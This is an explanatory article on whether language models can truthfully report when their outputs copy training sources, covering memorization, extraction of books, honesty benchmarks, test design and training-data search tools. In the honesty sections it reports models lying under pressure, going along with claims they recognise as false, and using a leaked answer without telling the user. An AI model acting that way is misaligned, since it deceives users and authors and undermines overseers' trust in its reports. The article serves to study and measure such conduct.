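# Can language models truthfully report when their outputs reproduce specific training sources?

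## What a truthful report of sources would have to say

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the words so far, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by using those probabilities to choose one word after another. The probabilities come from training on a very large collection of documents, including web pages, books and code. Sometimes the output matches one of those documents, for a phrase or for hundreds of pages, usually with no indication in the answer.

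A provenance report is a model's own statement of whether an output derives from a training source, and from which one. A user can get one just by asking "did you copy this?", but judging the answer requires knowing something about how the match could have come about and what "copied from" means.

### How a book gets into the weights

Language models are trained on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The training software feeds the model a stretch of a document, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's weights (billions of stored numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. It does this across the whole collection. Afterwards the model runs on the weights alone, and no weight is labeled with a title or an author. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) contrasts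 this with a file on a disk, where one can point to the ones and zeros that make up the file. The paper adds that even the people who build a model typically don't know exactly what it has retained or where.

A model can still contain the text. In the technical sense, a model has memorized a passage when training has led it to give that sequence an unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper's example starts from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Many continuations are possible in English, but Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model, puts overwhelming probability on the next token of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, then on the one after that. From a short snippet of the opening, they and their co-workers extracted a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. It matched the original at 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. The first sentence of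 *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of Orwell's text. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. It produced a plausible hard-boiled monologue but no passage from the book.

The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, an image compressed until it loses detail. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann amended the comparison to say that parts of the image are perfectly sharp.

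Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization rises log-linearly with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the data, and prompt length. (Log-linear means that each doubling adds a roughly constant amount.) *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports nearly the same curve for model size, but the rates differ a good deal between model families. For example, the open model OLMo3 memorizes less than OLMo2 at equal size. Rare text also makes up a larger share of what larger models memorize. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), rare sequences were 4.49% of what a model with 70 million weights had memorized and 11.34% for one with 12 billion. *Shared Path* (2025) compared prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens and found that longer ones drew out more memorized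 text, with a few exceptions.

Repetition in the training data makes copying more likely, but it isn't required. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long copied spans from the open model Comma and counted how often the first 50 tokens of each appeared in the training data. Depending on the prompt, 14% to 20% of these openings appeared only once. Inexact repeats matter too. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models assemble a passage from several overlapping or similar versions, which is a problem for any report that names a single source.

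Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics (the decision is under appeal), while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but, as far as present methods can show, not *Sandman Slim*. Passages that can be extracted only occasionally are harder to classify. If a passage appears once in a thousand tries, it seems odd to say that the model stored that output and not the other 999. But that rate is far higher than chance would produce. For comparable books published too late to be in the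 training data, the probability of a word-for-word match ranged from 10<sup>-27</sup> to 10<sup>-16</sup>. Lemley and Cooper tentatively think that the model has memorized such a passage in the engineering sense but probably doesn't contain a copy of it in the legal sense.

Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction depends too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the model itself encodes the work. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether the text comes out, not whether training put it in. That seems right at least for long extractions, since one sentence of Orwell can't have supplied the next few hundred pages.

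### Text in the prompt

Recall from the weights is easy to confuse with context copying, where the model copies text that a user pasted in or a search tool fetched. Text in the prompt is part of the input to every prediction, so the system can identify it as a source. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, written for Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) describe how Claude does this. The system splits fetched material into chunks, gives each an identifier, and attaches to a claim the identifiers of the chunks that support it. The first chatbots ran on a trained model alone and had no live access to sources. Similarly, when a model recalls a novel from its weights, its prompt contains neither the novel nor a record that the model trained on it.

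A footnote can also mislead readers about where a sentence came from. It shows where they can check the claim, but the model might have produced the same sentence from its weights without the page it fetched.

Context copying also makes tests of memory unreliable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages included in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds at the same rate. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have mistaken the copying for recall.

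### Four degrees of closeness

Reproduction comes in degrees. The table shows an invented two-sentence source and four outputs that a model might produce after training on it.

| Degree | Output |
|---|---|
| Verbatim (identical to the source) | The ferryman kept two ledgers. In the blue one he wrote what his passengers paid, in the grey one what they ought to have paid, and every spring he burned the blue one. |
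| Near-verbatim | The ferryman kept two ledgers: in the blue one he wrote what his passengers paid, in the gray one what they should have paid. Every spring he burned the blue one. |
| Paraphrased | The old man at the toll bridge had a pair of notebooks. One listed the coins he was owed and the other, bound in red, the coins he got. When the snow melted, the red one went into the stove. |
| Idea only | A night nurse logs the care her patients received and the care they deserved. On New Year's Eve she deletes the first file. |

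A search for identical strings finds the first of these, but only pieces of the second. The third keeps the content and structure but changes the words, names and order, and the fourth keeps only the idea of two accounts of which only the ideal one survives. (Researchers who compare program code use a similar scale of four clone types.) Much of the technical literature deals only with verbatim copying. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), for instance, mentions work on paraphrase and idea memorization but mainly covers verbatim text. Looser copying is not rare, though. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), blocking a model from copying word for word makes slightly altered or paraphrased versions of the memorized text more likely.

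### Three things "this came from S" can mean

Suppose a model reports that a paragraph came from source S. This could be a claim of similarity, that the paragraph and S are alike, which anyone with both texts can check. It could be a claim of exposure, that S was in the training data, which only someone with access to the data can check directly. Or it could be a claim of derivation, that the output would have been different if S had not been in the training data, which would take a second model trained without S to settle outright.

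Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model, which still finished about 40% of them. For these sequences, the new model showed similarity without exposure, at least to the exact text. The first model had trained on the same sequences and reproduced them, but removing them made no difference to the output, so its case showed similarity and exposure without derivation.

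Usually, near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces had survived the deletion, or the sequence was predictable anyway, like counting. When the researchers also deleted approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the set-up on a small open model and found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

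Researchers disagree about what this shows. Liu and colleagues think one can't define "in the training data" by overlapping strings. Cooper and colleagues answer that a near-duplicate should count as training data, because the model has trained on its content. They add that a claim of memorization needs a baseline from running the same test on matched text that the model can't have seen. That baseline isn't always low. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings of passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall at that length came from the text being predictable. Given both sides' results, the most a truthful report could say is often "from S or one of its near-copies", and for a short stock phrase it shouldn't name a source at all.

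Exposure usually occurs without the other two. The model was exposed to every document in its training data before it produced any output, but most of those documents made no noticeable difference to any given output. *Sandman Slim* is a less clear example of this, because although Llama's monologue did not match the book, it named the hero, James Stark, and gave his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. Those details came either from the novel or from reviews and fan pages about it, and neither a text comparison nor a list of training documents can show which.

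The night nurse is a case of derivation without similarity, if the model would not have invented her without the ferryman. Strictly, an output can't derive from a document the model never trained on, since nobody can remove from the data a document that was never in it. But a source can influence a model indirectly. If the training data held only a reviewer's summary of the ferryman story, the nurse's two files would still come from a text the model never trained on. Liu and colleagues produced a more contrived case by fine-tuning (further training) a model on data that was built from a target text but shared no string of a chosen length with it. The model then recited the target.

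Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A programmer who ships generated code that matches open-source code may owe that code's authors at least a copyright notice, and so needs to know about the similarity and whose code it is. Authors want credit or payment. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that a blanket licence can provide some kinds of payment without tracing individual outputs, but a reputation as an expert depends on having one's name on the work. They also warn that users may plagiarize without knowing it. A researcher about to publish a model's "new" idea needs to know who, if anyone, had it first, even if they worded it differently. An auditor looking for pirated books in the training data is asking about exposure and is interested in outputs only as evidence of it.

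### Accurate and honest

A model's report about its sources can be false without being a lie. The model might say an output is original when it reproduces a source (a false denial), say an original output reproduces a source (a false admission), or name a source that is wrong or doesn't exist (a misattribution).

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are true, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. They treat an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when asked neutrally. They then pressure the model to say something else and count a lie if its statement contradicts the belief. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record neither a belief nor a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) and, if anything,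 less honest (−60%). A model that knows more about books is therefore not necessarily more honest about its own use of them.

A model that prints a little-known poem and claims to have written it may or may not be lying. It is lying if it names the poet whenever someone asks neutrally and claims authorship only when the user has said that copying is forbidden. If it has no information that separates recalled lines from composed ones, the claim is a sincere mistake or expresses no belief at all. A report can also be correct by luck. A model that answers "original" to everything will be right about every original text, which may be most of what it writes, but its answers won't help the user tell original text from copied text. Any scoring of such reports has to account for this.

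*Truthful AI* (2021) offers a stricter standard. It defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting what it doesn't believe. A truthful system also avoids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have understood that. A model with no access to its sources seems negligent by that standard if it flatly says "this is entirely my own work", even sincerely, and would do better to say "I can't tell".

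All of this assumes that the model has a belief to compare with its statement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition where researchers can't find out what a model assesses as true. They may often be unable to find this out about the source of a model's output. Memorized text does leave one trace, which is that the model gives each successive word a high probability. But the model does the same when it continues a counting sequence, and a high probability doesn't identify the author.

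People sometimes retrieve an old idea from memory and take it for a new one, a similar mistake that psychologists call cryptomnesia. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* links it to lapses in keeping track of where ideas came from. In the standard experiment, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, members of a group take turns proposing answers to a problem, and later each tries to recall only their own and then to produce new ones. They plagiarize other people's answers at rates above chance. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier work in which warnings and rewards did not eliminate the error. Its own experiments found that the opposite error was even more common. When asked for a partner's ideas, people gave their own, which is similar to the false admission. Confidence isn't a safe guide either. In *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*,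 Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003) found that people were less sure of their plagiarized answers than of their correct ones, but still highly certain about a large proportion of the plagiarized ones.

The parallel is limited because a person who borrowed a tune heard it on some occasion, and may remember that occasion when someone plays the original. Training adjusts a model's weights without recording each encounter with a text, so the model may have no comparable memory to recover.

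## Designing the test and scoring the answers

Researchers test provenance reports in four steps. They collect outputs from a model, label each one as copied or original using a check that doesn't rely on the model's own report, ask the model where the output came from, and compare its answer with the label. A poor choice at any step can give a high score to a model whose reports are useless.

### Collecting and labelling the outputs

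Language models produce few long copies in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reviews an experiment in which researchers prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. Only 0.16% to 1.4% of the tokens the models generated belonged to spans of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. Researchers can find copies faster by prompting with the openings of training documents, but the resulting sample contains far more copying than a user would normally see, so the scoring has to correct for that.

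The test also needs documents that the model will reproduce, and a model may rarely reproduce text it has memorized. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text can't tell us much about disclosure, because the model almost never outputs it.

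If the training set is open and indexed, researchers can label verbatim copies by searching it. They mainly have to decide how long a match must be to count. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. The model produced the next ten tokens word for word for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence of copying, but a ten-token match is weak evidence by itself.

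A string search misses reworded copies, so the lack of a match doesn't by itself show that an output is original. A careful test therefore has a third label, "undecided", and reports how many outputs receive it.

### Asking for the report

A researcher can ask a model about its borrowing before, during or after generation. If the researcher asks beforehand ("will you be quoting anyone?"), the answer becomes part of the prompt and may steer the model away from quoting. Telling the model to mark borrowed passages as it writes would help readers most, but it can also change what the model writes. Asking afterwards doesn't change the output, so it is the best choice for measurement. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this set-up for a different kind of self-report. After the model's final answer, a system message requests a separate report on whether the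 answer followed the model's instructions.

The researcher can ask the model about its sources in the same conversation, or paste the output into a new one and ask there. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that in the same conversation the model can draw on the internal activity behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps, or whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on another model's. In a new conversation the model has only the text. Running both is worthwhile because if the model identifies copied passages equally well in each, its reports may rest entirely on recognizing the text.

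A yes-or-no question is easy to score but hides uncertainty, so the model should at least be allowed to answer "I can't tell". Asking for a probability lets the researcher decide later how high it must be to count as a "yes". Asking for the source gives an author or a programmer the most useful answer, and it helps reveal when a correct "yes" was a guess. The researcher can ask for the probability first and then the source.

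All of these questions prompt the model to think about copying, which most users' questions never do. A separate run should therefore check whether the model mentions the source without being asked. Such tests are rare. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all of them tested fabrication but only 18% tested omission. Claims about sources were also under-represented. They explain that omission is hard to test because someone has to specify what the model should have said. Here the label largely determines that, since a model that reproduces a source should usually mention it.

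### Counting the errors

For a yes-or-no report there are four possible results:

| | Model reports "copied" | Model reports "original" |
|---|---|---|
| **Output reproduces a source** | True admission | False denial |
| **Output is original** | False admission | True denial |

Three rates summarize them:

- Recall = true admissions / (true admissions + false denials)
- Precision = true admissions / (true admissions + false admissions)
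- False admission rate = false admissions / (false admissions + true denials)

Recall is the share of copied outputs that the model reports as copied, and precision is the share of its reports of copying that are true. Misattribution needs a separate measure, because a model can correctly report copying but name the wrong source. The simplest measure is the share of named sources that are correct, counting any near-copy of the true source as correct.

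Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs reproduce a source. A model that always answers "original" is 98% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the copies (zero recall). A second model reports copying for 80% of the copies and, wrongly, for 5% of the originals. It makes 16 correct reports of copying and 49 false ones, and wrongly labels 4 copies as original. Its accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the first model's, and only 16 of its 65 reports of copying (about a quarter) are correct. It could still help an editor a lot, because the editor could find most of the copies by checking 65 passages instead of 1,000. But plagiarism accusations based on its reports alone would be wrong about three times out of four.

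Precision depends heavily on how common copying is. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were copies, the same model would make 160 true admissions and 40 false ones, and its precision would be 80%. A test set full of copies therefore flatters the model. The remedy is to measure recall (*r*) and the false admission rate (*f*) on that set, then calculate precision for the share of copies expected in real use (*π*):

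precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Extra copies are still worth collecting because 20 are too few to measure recall precisely. If 16 of 20 are caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 56% to 94%.

If the model gives probabilities, the Brier score measures how close they come to the truth. Let *pᵢ* be the stated probability that output *i* is a copy, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Over *N* outputs,

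Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and higher scores are worse. The model that always answers "original" with complete certainty scores 0.020. The second model, if equally certain of every answer, scores 0.053 because it makes 53 errors. If it instead assigned a 25% probability of copying to the outputs it flags and 0.4% to the rest, roughly the true rates in the two groups, its score would improve to 0.016, although it would be no better at finding copies. Assigning 2% to every output scores 0.0196, and the Brier score should always appear next to that baseline.

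Published error rates need similar care. OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% in its confession tests, which is the chance, out of all answers, that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. By that measure, the model that never admits to copying would have a false-negative rate of only 2%, because it has only 20 copies to deny. Recall is more informative. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some of the hacking tests, the model confessed nearly 90% of the time when it had broken the rules.

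### Controls

Planted documents give the strongest evidence about exposure. Researchers write pairs of similar documents that exist nowhere else, such as biographies of invented people, and randomly choose one from each pair to include in the training data. Any systematic difference in how the model responds to the two groups must come from training. Researchers can also repeat some documents more often than others to see whether the model's reports improve as memorization gets stronger. This method requires control over training, so it is most practical with small models or fine-tuning. Results for an invented biography also may not carry over to a novel that thousands of web pages discuss.

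For a model that has already been trained, researchers can use matched documents published after its training cutoff as controls. Cooper and colleagues paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book in the same series. They had to remove some passages from the control because the new book repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. Sometimes no close match is possible. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so researchers testing his Sherlock Holmes stories have to use other mysteries or general prose as controls.

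In a provenance test, the researcher would prompt the model with openings from both books and ask about every continuation. A model that admits to copying equally often for both is probably responding to the style or the subject. The held-out outputs can also set the threshold for an admission. Cooper and colleagues compare a passage's score with the scores of *N* controls using

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

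The score here is the probability that the model generates the passage, but the model's stated probability of copying would work too. Counting a report as an admission only when *p* is at most 0.05 keeps the expected false admission rate at or below 5%, provided the controls are original and comparable to the outputs being tested.

Famous texts need a separate control, because a model can recognize the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* no matter who typed it. Researchers can insert a famous passage into the model's side of the conversation and ask whether the model produced it from memory. In a standard language model, the internal computation on a given text is the same whether the model chose the words or someone else inserted them, so the model's main clue to their origin is how probable it found each word. If it gives the same report for inserted passages as for its own, it is recognizing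 a well-known text and can't tell whether it generated that text. Researchers should also report results for famous and obscure sources separately, since a test made up of bestsellers could miss a total failure on little-known authors.

A text's fame can also mislead the person labelling it. Under one earlier method, a text counted as memorized if a short, specially optimized prompt could elicit it, and such a prompt was found for a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then also elicited a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's quotation, but this method can't show that it did.

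Finally, some outputs match a source because the task leaves little choice. A function that tests for leap years will look much the same whoever writes it. If several programmers, or models trained without the source, arrive at the same code independently, the match is poor evidence of copying and an admission would be misleading. (LiCoEval, a benchmark for licence compliance in generated code, tries to exclude such cases by requiring a striking similarity.)

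### Telling ignorance from dishonesty

Recall counts all false denials the same way, whether they are lies or mistakes. The MASK benchmark separates the two by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt first gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition. The researchers then ask about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. Another language model converts the answers into positions on the proposition, and a program compares them, without counting evasions as lies.

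Lying rates among the listed models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Scores based on human labels matched the automatic scores in 86.4% of a 150-example sample. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

The same design would work for provenance. After the model writes a passage, the researcher duplicates the conversation several times and asks one question in each duplicate, so that no question can influence the answer to another. Some duplicates ask neutrally whether the passage reproduces an existing work, and others ask indirectly, through whether a publisher would need anyone's permission to print it. In another, the user says that a competition disqualifies copied entries and asks the model to confirm that the passage is original. If the passage was in fact copied,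 the researcher scores a claim of originality as a lie if the model makes it only in the competition conversation, and as a sincere mistake if the model makes it in all of them.

The user must pressure the model without giving it new evidence. If the user adds that plagiarism software found no match, the model has a good reason to change its mind. The test should also include a user who angrily accuses the model of copying, because a model that believes its work is original can lie by saying it copied. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures the gap between the commitment a model expresses and its belief, which would let the test score answers by degree. For example, a model that puts the chance that its work is original at 40% when asked neutrally and at 95% under pressure has a gap of 55 percentage points, even though it never flatly contradicts itself.

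The variant of MASK in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) establishes a model's default belief from five neutral answers and discards the questions that the model gets wrong. That is sensible for studying lies but unsuitable for a provenance test, because it would remove the cases of sincere ignorance. The scoring procedure can also introduce errors. On MASK's factual items, *Just Ask Jev* (2026) found that a single deception score achieved an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.978, compared with 0.780 for its own version of MASK's multi-step grading, where abstentions and mistakes at each step had compounded.

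A more basic objection is that some of these "lies" may be acting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. It replied with stage directions, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the president that all was well. They also found that a prompt can change what a model appears to believe. When Gemini was told that it was a different model called Qwen, it was very hard to convince otherwise. In a provenance test, a prompt that begins "you are a celebrated poet" would risk both problems, so the pressure should come from an ordinary user with an ordinary reason to want original work.

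xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses MASK-Rectified, a 2026 revision of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. It gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These rates aren't comparable to Grok 2's 63.0%, because both the models and the grading rules changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still uses the public MASK questions, and reports that the model was less honest on them than other recent Claude models. When system prompts called for claims such as that the moon landing was faked, the model recognized in its written reasoning that they were false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm". A model could easily judge that reproducing a paragraph without crediting its source is low-harm too.

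MASK's count of lies is a minimum. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may fail if the model keeps up the lie, and a model that denies copying even when asked neutrally would appear not to know it had copied. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, are one attempt to detect such lies.

Another approach is to use tasks where the model is likely to know its source. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, for example in a reverted change, and checked whether the final message told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosure 70.1% of the time. This is context copying, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can trace what it recalls from its weights. But because the source was in the model's context, a lack of access to its training history can't explain why it didn't disclose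 it.

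## Searching the training data for word-for-word matches

To label an output as copied or original, researchers have to compare it with all of the model's training data. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning them all for every answer would take far too long, so researchers sort the collection once, in advance, and look strings up in it like words in a dictionary.

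### A sorted index of every position

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built the search engine behind the main tracing tools. Its core is a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, arranged in alphabetical order of the text that follows. For their toy string, "aabaca", the list looks like this:

| Order | Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
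| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

All occurrences of a string are in consecutive rows. The letter "a" begins the first four rows, for example, so it occurs four times, at positions 6, 1, 2 and 4. To find a string's rows, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the string, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 of these steps.

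The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its place in the order. The index for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes, and one 128-core machine built it in about two days. Counting how often a string occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, whatever the string's length. A table of counts for every five-token sequence in the same collection would take up 28 terabytes and wouldn't contain counts for six-token sequences.

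The order can also be used to find partial matches. The string "abba" doesn't occur in "aabaca", but it would belong between "abaca" and "aca". The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of those two neighbours. Since "abaca" shares "ab" and "aca" shares only "a", one lookup is enough to establish that "ab" is the longest opening of "abba" found anywhere in the text.

### From an answer to a list of documents

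*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that uses this shortcut to trace an answer to matching training documents within seconds. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest string starting there that also occurs in the training data, then discards any string that lies inside another. A string can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.

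The near-verbatim copy of the ferryman story makes a small example. Suppose the original is the whole corpus. The copy reads: "The ferryman kept two ledgers: in the blue one he wrote what his passengers paid, in the gray one what they should have paid. Every spring he burned the blue one." If each word and punctuation mark counts as a token, it has 35 tokens and yields these spans (leaving out a lone full stop):

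| Span | Tokens | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|
| the blue one he wrote what his passengers paid, in the | 12 | 10<sup>-33</sup> |
| The ferryman kept two ledgers | 5 | 10<sup>-22</sup> |
| spring he burned the blue one. | 7 | 10<sup>-20</sup> |
| one what they | 3 | 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| have paid | 2 | 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| in the | 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> |

The rarity score multiplies together how often each token occurs in the training data. With invented but plausible frequencies, "The ferryman kept two ledgers" scores

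10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-7</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>-22</sup>.

OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest scores, which here means two spans, or 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. The five-token span containing "ferryman" and "ledgers" scores lower than a seven-token span because those words are uncommon.

For each surviving span, the tool retrieves up to ten passages that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. It then uses BM25, a standard keyword-matching score, to rank the documents by how well they match the user's question and the model's answer. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the main steps took 4.46 seconds.

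An earlier version kept the longest spans instead of the rarest. When the developers switched to the rarest, the share of top-ranked documents that GPT-4o judged relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%, a gain of about seven conversations. "Relevant" means about the same subject as the answer, so a relevant document may not be the source.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. In one of their examples, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of hobbit fan fiction. But the fan fiction had borrowed Bilbo's line from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and the model could have picked it up from any page that quotes the film. Working out which documents changed the output requires methods that estimate influence instead of searching for strings.

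### How much models copy in ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, made an early estimate of how much of chat models' output matches text on the web. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for everyday tasks such as tutorials, film reviews and short stories, then measured the share of each answer that fell inside a string of at least 50 characters also found on the web. The average share ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%, while half of the stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match.

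For comparison, they ran the same check on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training cutoffs. In all three categories, the median human text had no match. The average overlap for film reviews was still over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that overlapped with older text by at least 80%, 101 copied earlier reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

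Memory explains only part of the models' overlap, though. When they wrote about news events from after their cutoffs, which they couldn't have read about, the overlap was still just over half as high as for earlier events. Long matches were much rarer than the averages suggest. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Some of the copied strings were quotations, which the models sometimes credited to the wrong speaker or to nobody.

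Later work could search the real training data and use a stricter definition of a match. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* presents PROPME, a framework that compares what a model copies when given harmless prompts with what it copies when given the start of a training document. The paper also presents SimpleTrace, an open-source version of OLMoTrace for large batches, which was about 19 times faster on the paper's largest index. Unlike OLMoTrace, SimpleTrace lets a match continue across sentences. In 360 test searches for known training text, it found the exact text every time and the document it came from 357 times. In the other three cases, the text occurred in more than ten documents.

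The tests used three base models, which have no chat training. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on a mixture of Common Pile and Dynaword, a Danish collection. OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on Dolma 3, a web-based collection of about 6 trillion tokens. Each model produced 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt. The table shows the share of outputs that contained a span of at least 50 tokens from the collection named in brackets.

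| Prompt | Comma (Common Pile) | DFM Decoder (Common Pile) | DFM Decoder (Dynaword) | OLMo 3 (Dolma 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| New sentence resembling the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

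Ordinary sentences drew out far less copying than document openings did. With no prompt at all, however, three of the four pairings copied at least as much as they did from document openings. (The exception is DFM Decoder on Common Pile, because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish.) PROPME summarizes each comparison as a propensity score,

propensity = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the rate for the harmless prompt and *b* is the rate for document openings. A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. OLMo 3 scores 0.08 for everyday sentences and 0.82 for no prompt.

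Much of the text produced from empty or one-word prompts was licences, code and templates. Of the 100 longest or fullest matches that the researchers inspected from OLMo 3 with no prompt, 72 contained code. About half of those from Comma contained code and about half contained a licence notice, with some overlap. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Many files open with a licence, so a model starting a document without a prompt may well begin with one too. But even counting only spans whose openings occurred once in the training data, Comma copied more often with no prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with document openings (5.1%). A provenance test should score boilerplate separately, because otherwise a model could get a good recall score mostly by identifying common text such as the MIT licence.

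When the prompt was the opening of a document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs continued with that document's next 50 tokens. Most of the long matches came from other documents. A tester who compared each output only with the prompt's source document would therefore have labelled a lot of copied text as original.

*Mimir* (2026) applied the same approach to a model with fewer than 2 billion weights. It found only two matches of 50 tokens or more in the outputs from 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English. The paper gives rates as low as 0.0000029%, but it divides by the number of training documents, not outputs, so its percentages can't be compared directly with PROPME's.

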